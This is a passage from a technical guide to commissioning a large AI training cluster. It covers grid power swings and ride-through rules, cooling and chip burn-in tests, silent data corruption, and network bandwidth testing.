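The position of the batteries also matters, because a large battery at the substation protects the grid but leaves the transformers and UPS units inside the site exposed to every power swing. Jensen and colleagues instead put a filter and a battery beside each rack. These respond without waiting for software, which can take up to a second to detect a change. Their prototype turned a sudden 80% drop into a gradual decline lasting at least 30 seconds, but it was rated at only 10 kilowatts, and a 72-chip rack in the reference cluster needs 144 kilowatts.

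Staggering the start takes little extra time if the run starts only once, but the delays add up when failures force frequent restarts. At Alberta's limit, the load would take 12 minutes to rise from 80 MW to 200 MW each time. Meta's method of letting healthy replicas continue should also help, because it keeps most of the load on.

An electricity meter that averages over 15 minutes would show the reference cluster's computing load as a steady 180 MW. The assessor needs to record a real training job with an instrument that takes many readings per second. Choukse and colleagues also recommend a permanent monitor that detects power swings at dangerous frequencies, slows the chips if one appears, and disconnects part of the load if that fails. The assessor can test the monitor by running a job designed to make power draw swing at a regular rate, starting with a few racks.

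### Why data centres drop off the grid together

A fault on the grid can also make a site's load disappear. When lightning or a broken part causes a short circuit on a transmission line, the voltage falls over a wide area for a fraction of a second, until protective switches isolate the line. Most factories and homes stay connected, but a data centre's UPS may detect the dip and switch the equipment to batteries. Nearby data centres experience the same dip and often use similar equipment with similar settings, so many switch at once. Some UPS controls also count disturbances and, after several in quick succession, keep the site on backup power until staff return it to the grid.

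Switching to backup power protects each data centre but leaves the grid with too much generation, which raises its frequency and voltage. *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* (Marshall, 2026) describes the failure of a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to earth, in Virginia in July 2024. Dozens of data centres switched to backup power, removing roughly 1,500 MW of demand according to Behr, but the grid kept operating.

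Better communication has not solved the problem. In May 2026 the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, told Marshall that it had "greatly reduced" such events in Virginia and in some cases perhaps eliminated them, but on 22 July a fault on a 230,000-volt line caused a loss about twice as large. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW and says that frequency rose rapidly across the eastern grid and took longer than usual to return to normal. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, gives 3,800 MW and reports that PJM called it the largest such event in its history. Neither explains the difference.

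The Texas grid is much smaller than the eastern one. Jensen and colleagues cite an estimate by its operator, ERCOT, that the sudden loss of 2,000 to 2,600 MW of data centres could destabilise it and cause widespread blackouts.

To check ride-through, an assessor has to compare the grid operator's requirements with the settings of every device that might disconnect, including the UPS, the rack power supplies, and the motor drives of pumps and fans. If the servers stay on but the pump drives trip, the chips will soon overheat.

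### NERC's alert and the planned standards

NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, for only the third time in its history, according to an analyst whom Marshall interviewed. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) recommends seven actions to the companies that plan and run the grid:

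1. Collect detailed data from each data centre for computer models of the grid, including its range of power, ramp rates, UPS settings and cooling load.
2. Study how much more of this load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings, or takes on a very different use, such as AI training in place of data storage.
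4. Establish a commissioning process, with tests at full load, at no load and at changed voltage.
5. Correct weaknesses on the grid side so that ordinary faults do not cut off data centres, and help the sites to improve their ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with data centres and issue instructions to them when needed to prevent emergencies.

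The first action responds to a gap in grid models. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that these models could not predict how 77% of the roughly 33,300 MW of operating data centres NERC evaluated would behave in a disturbance. Grid companies had to report their progress on NERC's recommendations by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise companies that ignore them.

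On 16 July, FERC (2026), the federal regulator of interstate electricity, ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The drafts that NERC (2026) opened for comment mainly cover connection studies and modelling data (CLO-001), operating data and communication (CLO-002), and protection settings and the recording of disturbances (CLO-003). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above, which would include the reference cluster. The drafts passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October. According to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, and FERC must approve the standards before they become binding.

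Compliance with these standards will not prove that a site can ride through a fault. NERC (2026) explained in a presentation to a Texas working group that the first set covers processes and omits technical details that are still evolving or may differ by region. FERC wants a plan for further standards in March 2027, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, and Henry reports that a NERC working group is drafting a proposal for a standard on performance during disturbances. Some regions are moving sooner. ERCOT is already introducing mandatory ride-through requirements, as Bell (2026) reports in *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers*, and PJM proposed its own in November. For now, an assessor has to ask which rules the local operator applies.

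### Generating power on site

A developer that cannot get a grid connection in time may build its own power station, usually with gas turbines. This avoids the wait for new transmission lines, but it makes power swings harder to manage. At an isolated site, a handful of turbines must absorb a 120 MW swing that hundreds of generators would share on a large grid.

Suppose the turbines at the reference site store 1,500 megajoules of energy in their spinning parts. If the load drops by 120 MW, the turbines keep producing the same power at first, and the surplus speeds them up. Without correction, they would gain 120 megajoules, or 8%, in one second. This would raise their speed by about 4% and the frequency from 60 to more than 62 hertz. Jensen and colleagues give 59.9 to 60.1 hertz as the normal range in the United States. The turbines' controls would react within that second, but probably too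 slowly to keep the frequency in range, so an isolated site needs batteries or power smoothing on the chips from the first day.

On-site gas generation also needs more spare capacity. Five 50 MW turbines would cover the site's 240 MW. A sixth would cover a breakdown, and a seventh would cover a breakdown while another turbine is being maintained. The assessor should read the gas contract as critically as a grid contract, because an interruption to the gas supply would stop all seven turbines at once.

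Many sites will combine grid power with on-site generators. If the generators run alongside the grid, NERC recommends in its alert that planners model them fully. If they start only when the grid fails, switching to them removes the site's load from the grid as suddenly as switching to batteries does.

### Commissioning in stages

Commissioning begins at the manufacturer's factory, where engineers run the transformers, generators, UPS units and coolant distribution units because faults are cheapest to repair there. Once the equipment is in place, inspectors check that the installers have connected the right cables in the right order, tightened every joint, and set each protective device to the value in the design. A loose joint can overheat under load. A wrong setting may go unnoticed until a fault occurs, and could then shut down a whole hall instead of one row.

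Technicians then test each system on its own. A generator runs at its rated load for several hours, a UPS discharges its batteries for its rated time, and a transfer switch moves the supply from the grid to the generator and back. They test the cooling system in a similar way, first pump by pump and then as a complete circuit.

The integrated test runs the power and cooling systems together. Technicians install load banks in place of the expensive servers. These are large electric heaters that consume as much power as the future equipment, and some heat the air while others heat the coolant. With the hall at full load, the technicians cut the grid supply and check that the batteries carry the load until the generators take over. They then stop a generator, a UPS unit, a pump and a chiller, usually one at a time. After each failure, the load should stay within the design limits and the system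 should return to normal without improvised repairs.

Few operators can obtain 200 MW of load banks, so they usually test one hall at a time. The shared parts, such as the substation and the main water circuit, therefore do not get a full test until the chips are running. A cooling system that passes in January may still fail on a hot afternoon in July, so engineers must repeat the test in summer or calculate the effect of the higher temperature.

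Load banks also react differently from servers to a change in voltage. When the voltage falls by 10%, a load bank that works as a simple heater consumes 19% less power, which reduces the strain on the grid. A server's power supply draws about 11% more current to keep its power constant, which increases the strain. NERC therefore recommends raising and lowering the voltage by 10% where possible, with the computing equipment installed and running, for example by changing the main transformer's setting. NERC also recommends that the grid company warn nearby power stations beforehand, and check its computer model against the site as built.

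### Testing the liquid cooling

A cooling test first has to show that enough coolant reaches every rack. A rack of 72 chips in the reference cluster produces 144 kilowatts of heat. If water carries all of it away and warms by 10°C, the rack needs about 3.4 litres per second. At 80% of that flow, the water warms by 12.5°C and the chips get hotter. Racks at the far end of a pipe are the most likely to receive too little. The assessor should ask for the flow and temperature of each rack at full load, since an average for the hall could hide a few racks with too little flow.

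The coolant must also be clean. The metal plates on the chips contain channels that are often about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and metal shavings, pipe sealant or bacteria can block them. Before connecting any servers, technicians flush the pipes through a temporary bypass until the filters stay clean, then send samples to a laboratory. They should sample again a few weeks later, because corrosion and bacteria take time to develop.

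Some leaks are likely because there are so many connections. If each of the 18 servers and nine switch units in a rack has one inlet and one outlet, the reference cluster has about 75,000 connections. If one in 10,000 leaked during the run, there would be seven or eight leaks. Technicians first pressurize the pipes above their working pressure and watch for a drop. They then wet a leak sensor to check whether the alarm identifies the right rack and the valves close off only that rack, since shutting down a whole row for a small leak would cause a large interruption.

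If a cooling pump stops, a chip can overheat within seconds. Suppose a chip produces 1,400 watts, and its cooling plate and the liquid inside it absorb 400 joules for every degree they warm. Without flow, they warm by 3.5°C per second, so a chip that normally runs 35°C below its limit reaches that limit after about ten seconds. It then slows itself down, and if that is not enough, it switches off. A standby generator may take just as long to start, so the pumps need battery power as much as the servers do. An intruder with access to the pump controls could cause the same failure, so the security assessment covers those controls too.

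If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the hall takes longer to overheat because the water in the building's circuit absorbs heat. A 20 MW hall would warm 100 cubic metres of water by 10°C in about three and a half minutes, and some chillers take longer than that to restart. The test team should stop a pump at full load and time how long the reserve pump takes to restore the flow, then do the same with the chillers. It should also stop the flow completely on a single rack to confirm that the chips' thermal protection works.

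### Signs of weakness and reasons not to start

The first sign of a weak power supply or cooling loop is often throttling rather than an outage. Chips throttle, or slow down, when they are too hot or the rack has reached its power limit. Their servers then lag behind the others, which can look like a software or network problem. If the slow chips share a cooling pipe or power unit, or slow down every afternoon, the cause is more likely to be the building's power or cooling.

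Breakers that trip without an obvious fault may be unable to handle the short power peaks at the start of each training step. Lights that flicker in time with training, or a regular wave that grows in the power recording, suggest oscillation. If either sign appears, the operator should slow or stop the job immediately.

The developer should not start the run if the site cannot draw its full planned power, if its load swings exceed the grid operator's limits, or if it disconnects during a voltage dip it should ride through. The same applies if a coolant sample fails, chips throttle at full load, or a reserve pump starts too late. An unexplained shutdown during the integrated test should also delay the run, even if it doesn't recur in the test, because there are many chances for it to happen again over 64 days of training.

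Smaller faults need not delay the whole run. If a spare generator is late, the developer can accept a higher risk of interruption for a few weeks and save checkpoints more often. If one hall fails its cooling test, training can begin in the others with fewer replicas. After each repair, the test team should repeat the failed test and any others the repair could have affected. For example, a new UPS setting can stop a false alarm but leave the site unable to ride through a brief power disturbance.

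## Testing chips and servers

Once a hall can carry its load, technicians test the servers. The reference cluster has 25,000 servers with four chips each, so the tests have to run automatically and on many servers at once. AMD, NVIDIA and the cloud operator Crusoe publish procedures that begin with checks lasting seconds and end with hours at full load. Crusoe runs up to 30 tests on every new server. A server that fails stays out of service until technicians have repaired or replaced it and repeated the tests.

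### From inventory to comparison

The assessor first checks the hardware against the order, using software to list every chip, network card and drive in the server and comparing the list and its serial numbers with the delivery papers. AMD's *System Validation* gives a command that shows each GPU and the properties of its PCIe link, which connects it to the rest of the server. A badly seated card can still appear in the list while its link runs at half its width, so Crusoe treats any link below its rated width or speed as a critical fault. *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026) describes a fault that is easier to overlook. After a reset during start-up, a server may have seven virtual network interfaces instead of eight, and a job that needs eight can hang.

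Firmware (the software built into each device), drivers and settings should be the same on every server. In AMD's acceptance guide, technicians get one server fully working and then copy its configuration to the others. The assessor should keep the list of versions, because a bug may appear months later. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of drive failures in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs to a firmware bug. Matching version numbers do not rule out tampering, so the security assessment checks for it by attestation.

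NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* describes four levels of diagnostics, each including the tests from the levels below it. The times in the table are for a server with four H100-generation GPUs, and the faults listed are based on NVIDIA's *Diagnostics*.

| Level | Time | Faults that it adds to the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 2.5 seconds | Missing drivers, blocked access to a GPU, memory that awaits repair |
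| 2 | Under 2.5 minutes | Memory errors, low memory bandwidth, slow or unreliable links |
| 3 | Under 10 minutes | Wrong results or unstable speed under load, failure to reach full power, broken paths between GPUs |
| 4 | Under 45 minutes | Stuck or leaking memory cells, power supplies that cannot follow rapid changes in load |

The power test in level 4 matters because the power load rises and falls at every training step. Crusoe runs 20 such cycles on each server, since weak power hardware can pass a steady test and fail a pulsed one. According to NVIDIA, a diagnostic may fail because of the host, the cooling or another program rather than a faulty chip, and the result does not determine whether the owner can return the chip. If a GPU remains suspect, Dell's *PowerEdge* advises technicians to run NVIDIA's more thorough field diagnostics.

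Technicians then read the error counters. Chips correct most small memory errors and can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one. NVIDIA's test fails a GPU if such a replacement has failed or is still pending. A pending replacement may only need a reset, but until then the GPU can keep using the bad address, and the error count keeps rising. Links resend damaged data, and counters record how often. By default, NVIDIA allows 80 resends per GPU, ten times the number it expects, in a test that should last less than a minute. A GPU with 60 resends would therefore pass, even if nearby GPUs had only three each.

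For the sustained-load test, AWS's *GPU Stress Testing and Validation* instructs technicians to log temperature and power every second, check clock speeds and memory errors, and keep the chips below 85°C. A temperature limit alone would miss some slow chips. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) compares four GPUs in Amazon's training cluster. The two coolest, at 50°C and 60°C, ran at 1.93 gigahertz, but one at 69°C had slowed to 1.78 and one at 77°C to 1.38. The hottest was 28% slower than the coolest but would not have triggered a warning set at 85°C.

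Finally, the assessor compares each chip with its peers. NVIDIA's diagnostic can fail a GPU whose speed is below a chosen percentage of its server's average, but the default is zero, which turns the check off. Even with a higher setting, four equally slow chips in one server would pass. Comparing servers across the whole hall is better, and Yeruva suggests setting thresholds from fleet-wide results. This can still miss a fault that every server shares, such as coolant that is too warm, so the assessor also needs an absolute minimum. For the reference cluster, this could be the 80% of peak throughput assumed in the step calculation.

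Default thresholds need particular scrutiny because they can be too low to catch a degraded server. In the AMD procedure that Yeruva describes, a healthy server with eight GPUs exchanges data at about 250 to 300 gigabytes per second, and one degraded link cuts that rate by 15% to 30%. Yeruva writes that the test finds such a server, but its default threshold is 100 gigabytes per second. The degraded server would still reach at least 175 gigabytes per second and pass, unless the operator had raised the threshold.

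### How long burn-in should last

Burn-in means running new hardware at full load for hours or days to expose early failures. Crusoe distinguishes hard failures, such as a GPU that does not start, from soft failures, which appear only under sustained heat and electrical stress. A short test is enough to find the hard failures. Soft failures need a longer test, so that heat has time to spread through the rack and loosen a poor contact, and rare errors have more chances to occur.

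Recommended test lengths vary widely. AWS lists runs of 1 to 30 minutes for one popular stress tool. The single-server tests in AMD's guide add up to about 32 hours, plus optional 24-hour training jobs. RDP, a hardware vendor, suggests 24 to 48 hours at nearly full power. AMD and AWS don't say how many faults each extra hour reveals, so there is little evidence for any particular number of days.

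The best available data suggest that many defects appear too late for any practical burn-in to catch. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) recorded when defective GPUs at ByteDance first returned wrong results. Burn-in exposed only 25% of them. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. If the failures in the first two months were evenly spread, one more week of burn-in would have found only about another 3% of the defects. These figures cover one kind of fault at one company, and other problems, such as loose cables or weak power supplies, may well appear sooner.

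Idle chips are expensive. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), a digest of a SemiAnalysis article, gives a total cost of $1.42 per hour for an H100 and about 1.6 times as much for a GB200. At the GB200 rate, a day's delay to the reference cluster would cost about $5.5 million, though these figures are second-hand.

Another way to judge an extra day of burn-in is to count the interruptions it prevents. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimate for 100,000 GPUs, the 64-day run would have about 5,100 failures. If each restart takes ten minutes, 144 restarts take a day. An extra day of burn-in therefore makes up for the delay if it prevents about 3% of the failures. The share has to be larger if healthy replicas can continue during a restart, because each failure then wastes less computing time. If a finished hall is waiting for the rest of the site anyway, a longer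 burn-in costs little more than the electricity.

An operator can make up for the missing evidence by counting daily failures in the first hall it tests. If there are 40 failures on the first day, nine on the second and one on the third, two days of testing are probably enough for later halls with the same hardware.

### Servers that pass every test but run slowly

Component tests check one part at a time, usually for minutes, while training uses every part together for weeks. Liu and colleagues found servers at Amazon that had passed burn-in and the standard network test but still delayed training. In one case a network adapter had failed, and the communication software had redirected its traffic through another GPU's adapter. The server passed the network test because the data still arrived. With one adapter carrying the traffic of two, each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4.

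Other faults were just as hard to see. Some servers drew 10% to 15% less power than average and did less arithmetic, although their clock speeds and utilisation looked normal. Unsuitable settings for the CPUs, which load data and coordinate communication, reduced training speed by up to 15% although the GPUs had no faults.

Guard, which Liu and colleagues presented in May 2026, looks for such servers in two ways. During training, it collects temperatures, clock speeds, power and network errors every 30 to 60 seconds and compares each server with others in the same job. It flags a server only if several measurements stay abnormal over consecutive periods. The response depends on how much the job has slowed:

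- With no measurable slowdown, the server stays in the job under closer observation.
- With a slowdown of about 10%, the operator waits for the next checkpoint before acting.
- At 20% or more, the job restarts immediately with a replacement.

Servers that leave the job then go through an offline test called a node sweep. It measures the sustained speed of every GPU and of the links between each pair of GPUs, then tests communication between two servers. The researchers also tried groups of four and eight servers, but testing two at a time revealed most of the network faults. A sweep takes one to two hours, so an assessor could also run it on new servers before acceptance.

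After Amazon introduced Guard, the average training step fell from 17 seconds to 10, which means 70% more steps per hour. Variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%. The average time to a failure was 16.7 hours, compared with 6.6 hours when the operator used only burn-in and network tests. MFU rose from 5% to 17%.

The developers took these measurements themselves from production jobs over several months, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement. The cluster also seems to have had unusually large problems to begin with, since even an MFU of 17% is less than half the 40% planned for the reference cluster. A well-run site would probably gain much less.

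In samples of 1,000 healthy and 1,000 slow servers, Guard wrongly flagged 12.4% of the healthy ones and missed 7.8% of the slow ones. If the same rates applied to the reference cluster, and 250 of its 25,000 servers were slow, Guard would flag about 230 slow servers and about 3,070 healthy ones. Only 7% of its alarms would be correct, so a flagged server needs a second test before anyone replaces it.

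### Wrong results without an error

A chip can also run at full speed but calculate incorrectly. In silent data corruption, a hardware fault produces a wrong result and the chip reports no error. The all-reduce then spreads the error. If four gradients should add up to 8 but one is computed as 30 instead of 3, every replica receives 35 and applies it to its copy of the model.

Error correction does not help, because it protects stored data and the fault is in the arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in temperature limits, clock speeds or memory error counts that could identify the defective ones. The manufacturer suspected that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

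Meta (2025) describes two common ways a wrong value affects training. The value may become "not a number", a marker for an invalid result, which spreads through later calculations until the job stops. Or it may remain plausible, so that training seems normal for weeks while the model fails to improve. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that an error's size poorly predicts the harm it does, since some large errors fade during training while others do lasting damage.

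Engineers easily mistake these faults for software bugs. During a run at ByteDance, the training loss, which measures the model's error, suddenly jumped. Engineers restarted the run nine times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped again in five of those restarts, not always at the same step. A bug would normally recur at the same step, so the engineers stopped the job and looked for a defective GPU.

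Operators have reported several rates:

- Meta estimates about one silent fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 100 affected chips in the reference cluster.
- Lockwood, in *Silent data corruption*, cites six incidents in Meta's 54-day training run on 16,000 H100 chips.
- On Meta's later job with 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, to silent corruption or other numerical errors.
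- *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites Google's report of an event every week or two while it trained Gemini.
- Zheng and colleagues report 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance, but not how many GPUs the company has.

These figures are hard to compare because the first counts faulty devices and most of the others count incidents that somebody noticed. All except Meta's estimate are probably too low, since unnoticed errors are not counted.

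### Finding a chip that calculates incorrectly

Testers can expose such a chip by giving several chips the same calculation and comparing the answers. Healthy chips of the same type return identical results, down to the last bit, if they perform the same operations in the same order. The order matters because computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the last digits. Ordinary training software varies the order to save time. ByteDance keeps the order fixed, which reduces speed by less than 0.01%.

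When a job behaves strangely, ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, reloads the last checkpoint and splits the cluster into halves that process the same data. It then compares short fingerprints of the results that pass between pipeline stages. It finds the group with the deviating result in fewer than 100 training steps, and the job resumes without that group within an hour. Engineers then repeat the calculation layer by layer on the suspect group and a healthy one until they find the defective GPU.

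An assessor can use the same principle before accepting a cluster. Meta runs a model with known results for a few training steps and checks the outcome. On a new cluster, every group of chips could run identical steps, and the assessor would look more closely at any group whose results differed from the majority. The steps should come from the planned run if possible, because many defects appear only with particular operations and data. Of the GPUs with confirmed defects at ByteDance, one common stress tool found 20%, the hardware diagnostics found 30%, and a tool that searches for inputs that reveal defects found 37.5%.

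SDCHunter found all of the confirmed defects, but that is little evidence of how well it finds defects that nobody has confirmed. It found 91% of the errors that the researchers inserted deliberately.

No screening can show that a chip is free of such faults. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a single arithmetic unit that multiplied two billion pairs per second would need about 290 years to try them all. The result can also depend on temperature, voltage and the chip's age. Repeating a smaller test helps only if the fault occurs often enough:

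chance of detection = 1 − (1 − error rate per test)^number of tests

If a chip fails one test in 10,000, 1,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, and about 30,000 are needed for a 95% chance. The rarest fault at ByteDance appeared once in 100 million repetitions, so a 95% chance of finding it would require about 300 million tests. These estimates hold only if every test uses data that can trigger the fault.

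Screening therefore has to continue after acceptance. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs shorter tests alongside normal work. Meta's *Silent errors* (2022), which covers ordinary processors, reports that within 15 days the short tests found 70% of the faults that maintenance tests could take six months to find. Only the maintenance tests found the other 30%.

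### What to do with a doubtful server

If a fault has a known cause, such as old firmware or a loose cable, technicians should repair it, repeat the failed test, and then run a one- to two-hour sweep. Repeated repairs should have a limit. Amazon replaces a server that needs attention three times within a week, although Liu and colleagues note that the right number may differ at other sites.

Technicians should quarantine a server that has returned an unexplained wrong result, even if it passes every later test. Zheng and colleagues found that the damage is irreversible and that errors usually become more frequent. Technicians can repeat the suspect calculation offline to gather evidence for a warranty claim, but they should not keep the server as a spare for the run.

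A server that calculates correctly but slowly may be acceptable as a spare, depending on how the run handles failures. The reference cluster has 200 replicas, so continuing without one of them slows the run by 0.5%. A spare that makes every step 3% longer would slow it about six times as much, so the developer should leave it out. But if the run would otherwise have to stop, the slow spare is worth using until a better one arrives.

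## Testing the network and storage

A server that passes its own tests can still spend much of its time waiting for data from other servers. The step calculation for the reference cluster was based on each chip being able to send 0.9 terabytes per second within its rack and 0.1 between racks, and on storage being able to take in a 28 TB checkpoint in about a minute. Technicians have to test whether the installed equipment reaches these speeds when all the chips use it at once.

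### The layout of the fabric

The gap between the two networks can be even wider than in the reference cluster. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pre-trained on 6,144 GB300 chips. Each chip has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth within its rack, counting both directions, but only 400 gigabits per second between racks. In one direction, the bandwidth within the rack is 18 times higher. The reference cluster has similar chips but twice the bandwidth between racks, so a buyer cannot infer network speed from the chip's name.

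Makers rate network cards in gigabits per second (Gb/s), while most tests report gigabytes per second (GB/s). A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so a 400 Gb/s card carries 50 GB/s.

The fabric between racks has two or three layers of switches. It is called non-blocking, or not oversubscribed, if all chips can send at full speed at once. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's three-layer fabric, which groups racks into zones and joins several buildings. Between zones the oversubscription is 1:2.8, down from 1:7 in the network that trained Llama 3. If all chips send to other zones at once, each gets about 36% of its port's speed. In the reference cluster that would be 36 GB/s instead of 100.

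Whether this matters depends on which traffic crosses between zones. If the reference cluster's all-reduce crosses, it would take 0.45 seconds instead of 0.16, but much of it could still overlap with arithmetic. Splitting a group of ten chips between two zones would slow the whole run, because the chips do about 33,000 FLOP per byte exchanged within the group, and a chip on such a link would need to do 70,000 to stay busy. The assessor therefore needs the plan that assigns replicas and groups to racks as well as the network drawing.

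Some designs save on switches in other ways. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with a rails-only fabric, in which network cards in the same position in every server share a group of switches. This costs less and simplifies the wiring, but it is slightly slower unless the software keeps traffic within each group. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiplane fabric, which splits each 800 Gb/s card into four 200 Gb/s links, each to a separate network, or plane. Two layers of switches can then connect about 128,000 cards, and a card that loses one plane still has the other three.

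### From single cables to the whole cluster

The tests begin with the cables. Switches can report which device is at the other end of each cable, so software can compare the connections with the plan. A cable in the wrong port often still works, but its traffic may take a longer route or overload another link.

Technicians then check the speed of every link and count its errors under load. Khashab and colleagues report that a noticeable share of the optical cables in a new cluster malfunction. For example, dust from the construction site can get into a connector and cause errors or make the link flap (drop out and come back). Operators switch off such links so they don't slow the others.

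Which links are missing matters as well as how many. Suppose two switches connect to the same 16 switches in the layer above. The first has lost its links to two of them, and the second has lost its links to two others. Each still has 87.5% of its capacity, but traffic between them can use only 12 of the 16 routes, or 75%.

Next, servers exchange data in pairs. The reference cluster's 25,000 servers form 12,500 pairs, which can all run at the same time if the fabric is non-blocking. AWS's *NCCL Performance Tests on Slurm* flags any result more than 5% from the mean. In its sample output, three tests reached 362 to 368 GB/s and one reached only 310. A slow result could be caused by either server, so technicians retest each one with a server known to be good. The median is a safer reference than the mean when there are few results. If the slow test had reached only 290 GB/s, it would have lowered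 the mean enough for two of the three healthy results to be flagged as well.

Technicians then test larger groups of chips. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Cluster Communication with NCCL Tests* starts with the four chips of one server, continues with two servers in the same rack, and ends with three servers in different racks. Each step adds one kind of link, so if a test fails, the new link is the likely cause. The largest of these tests uses only 12 chips, so to complete the acceptance test, technicians still have to test full racks, then several racks, and finally the whole cluster.

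Some problems appear only at full scale. Before chips can exchange data, software has to connect them. Salpekar and colleagues found that this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, which is a third of the ten minutes that a restart can take. Si and colleagues found that with more than 64,000 participants, some connections failed without an error message because a queue had overflowed. They tested at this scale without GPUs by running the communication software on ordinary servers that each imitated 32 GPUs, so 3,072 servers could stand in for a cluster of about 98,000. A developer could do the same while waiting for the chips to arrive.

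The final test should match the traffic of the planned run. The reference cluster runs 500 simultaneous all-reduces of 200 chips each, one for every position in a replica. Technicians should start all 500 at once and record the time of the slowest. A single all-reduce across all 100,000 chips, which the run never performs, could be slow even on a healthy fabric, because small delays add up as data passes from chip to chip.

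### Bus bandwidth

For a transfer between two chips, the data size divided by the time is a good measure of how well the hardware performs. For large operations that involve many chips, AMD's *RDMA and RCCL Benchmarking* recommends bus bandwidth instead. *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives the formula for an all-reduce among n chips:

bus bandwidth = (data size ÷ time) × 2(n − 1) ÷ n

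The last part of the formula comes from the amount of data each chip sends. In a common method, the chips form a ring and send pieces of the data to their neighbours. The first pass around the ring adds up the pieces, and the second distributes the totals. Each chip sends (n − 1)/n of the data in each pass.

Suppose 1,024 chips in 128 servers sum 8 GB of data in 0.044 seconds. Dividing the data size by the time gives about 182 GB/s. Multiplying that by the factor 2 × 1,023 ÷ 1,024, which is almost 2, gives a bus bandwidth of about 360 GB/s. Each server has eight 400 Gb/s cards, which together carry 400 GB/s, so the test reached about 90% of their capacity.

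The factor is 1.88 for 16 chips and almost exactly 2 for 16,000, so each chip sends hardly any more data as the cluster grows. On a non-blocking fabric, bus bandwidth should therefore stay nearly flat as the number of servers increases. If bandwidth is 360 GB/s with 128 servers and 355 GB/s with 1,000, but 250 GB/s with 4,000, the fault is probably in the part of the fabric that only the 4,000-server test used.

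Tests on very few servers can give results that are too high. AWS, for example, expects more than 400 GB/s from servers whose network cards carry exactly that much. Bus bandwidth is calculated from how long the test takes, not measured from the traffic. The software may first add up the data inside each server, and so send less between servers than the formula assumes. With two servers of eight chips each, the formula counts 1.88 bytes for every byte of data, although only one has to cross between the servers in each direction. Some decline in measured bandwidth is therefore normal as the test grows from two servers to about 16.

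Message size also affects the result. AWS warns that the average printed at the end of its test is misleading because it covers all message sizes. It considers 8 GB and 16 GB the important sizes for most AI work. In the reference cluster, the all-reduce between replicas handles 8 GB per chip, but the exchange within a group of ten handles only 100 MB at a time, so both sizes need to be tested.

An all-reduce test can miss a slow network card in a rack of 72 connected chips. In the reference cluster, a rack's 72 cards can together carry 7,200 GB/s, but the links inside the rack limit an all-reduce to 900 GB/s. If the software spreads the traffic over all the cards, one running at half speed may not change the result. Technicians should therefore repeat the test with the links inside the rack switched off, as Khashab and colleagues did in one experiment, so that each chip depends on its own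 card.

### Finding the cause of a drop

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One server is slow with every partner | A bad card, cable or setting in that server | Repeat the pair test after replacing the cable or card |
| Two neighbouring servers have delays as long as distant ones | A miscabled link | Compare the ports with the cabling plan |
| All servers below one switch slow down when they send together | A congested switch, or too few working links above it | Count the working links and measure the queues |
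| Different pairs are slow each time the test starts | Poor routing, which puts several transfers on one link | Compare the traffic on parallel links |
| Bandwidth falls when the test spreads to another zone | Oversubscription | Compare the fall with the ratio in the design |

Poor routing is common on ordinary Ethernet, where a fixed rule assigns each transfer to a link even if that link is already busy. Khashab and colleagues tested this on 64 servers with 400 Gb/s cards. The median pair reached 300 Gb/s, but some reached only 25 Gb/s. When switches chose a link for each packet according to how busy the links were, 99% of pairs reached at least 377 Gb/s. Such switches also make diagnosis easier, because parallel links should carry equal traffic and an imbalance points to a fault or a wrong setting.

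Measuring network traffic at short intervals can reveal causes of slowdowns that ordinary monitoring misses. During the start-up of one cluster, NVIDIA's engineers saw occasional drops in training speed. They recorded traffic at intervals of at most ten milliseconds and traced the drops to a background program using up the servers' resources. After they stopped it, the cards still did not reach full speed, which led them to an error in the communication software's settings.

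A slow server can be hard to recognise from timings alone. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the server causing a delay usually records the shortest communication time, because it joins each exchange last, when the others are already waiting. Meta's tool for finding such servers collects data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults that made jobs hang, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. These jobs each used only hundreds of GPUs, so accuracy on 100,000 could be lower. Si and colleagues describe a case in which a job on 8,000 GPUs kept restarting. They found the first all-reduce that failed, and then the server that stopped sending first, which had a faulty network card.

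### Rare delays, competing traffic and failed links

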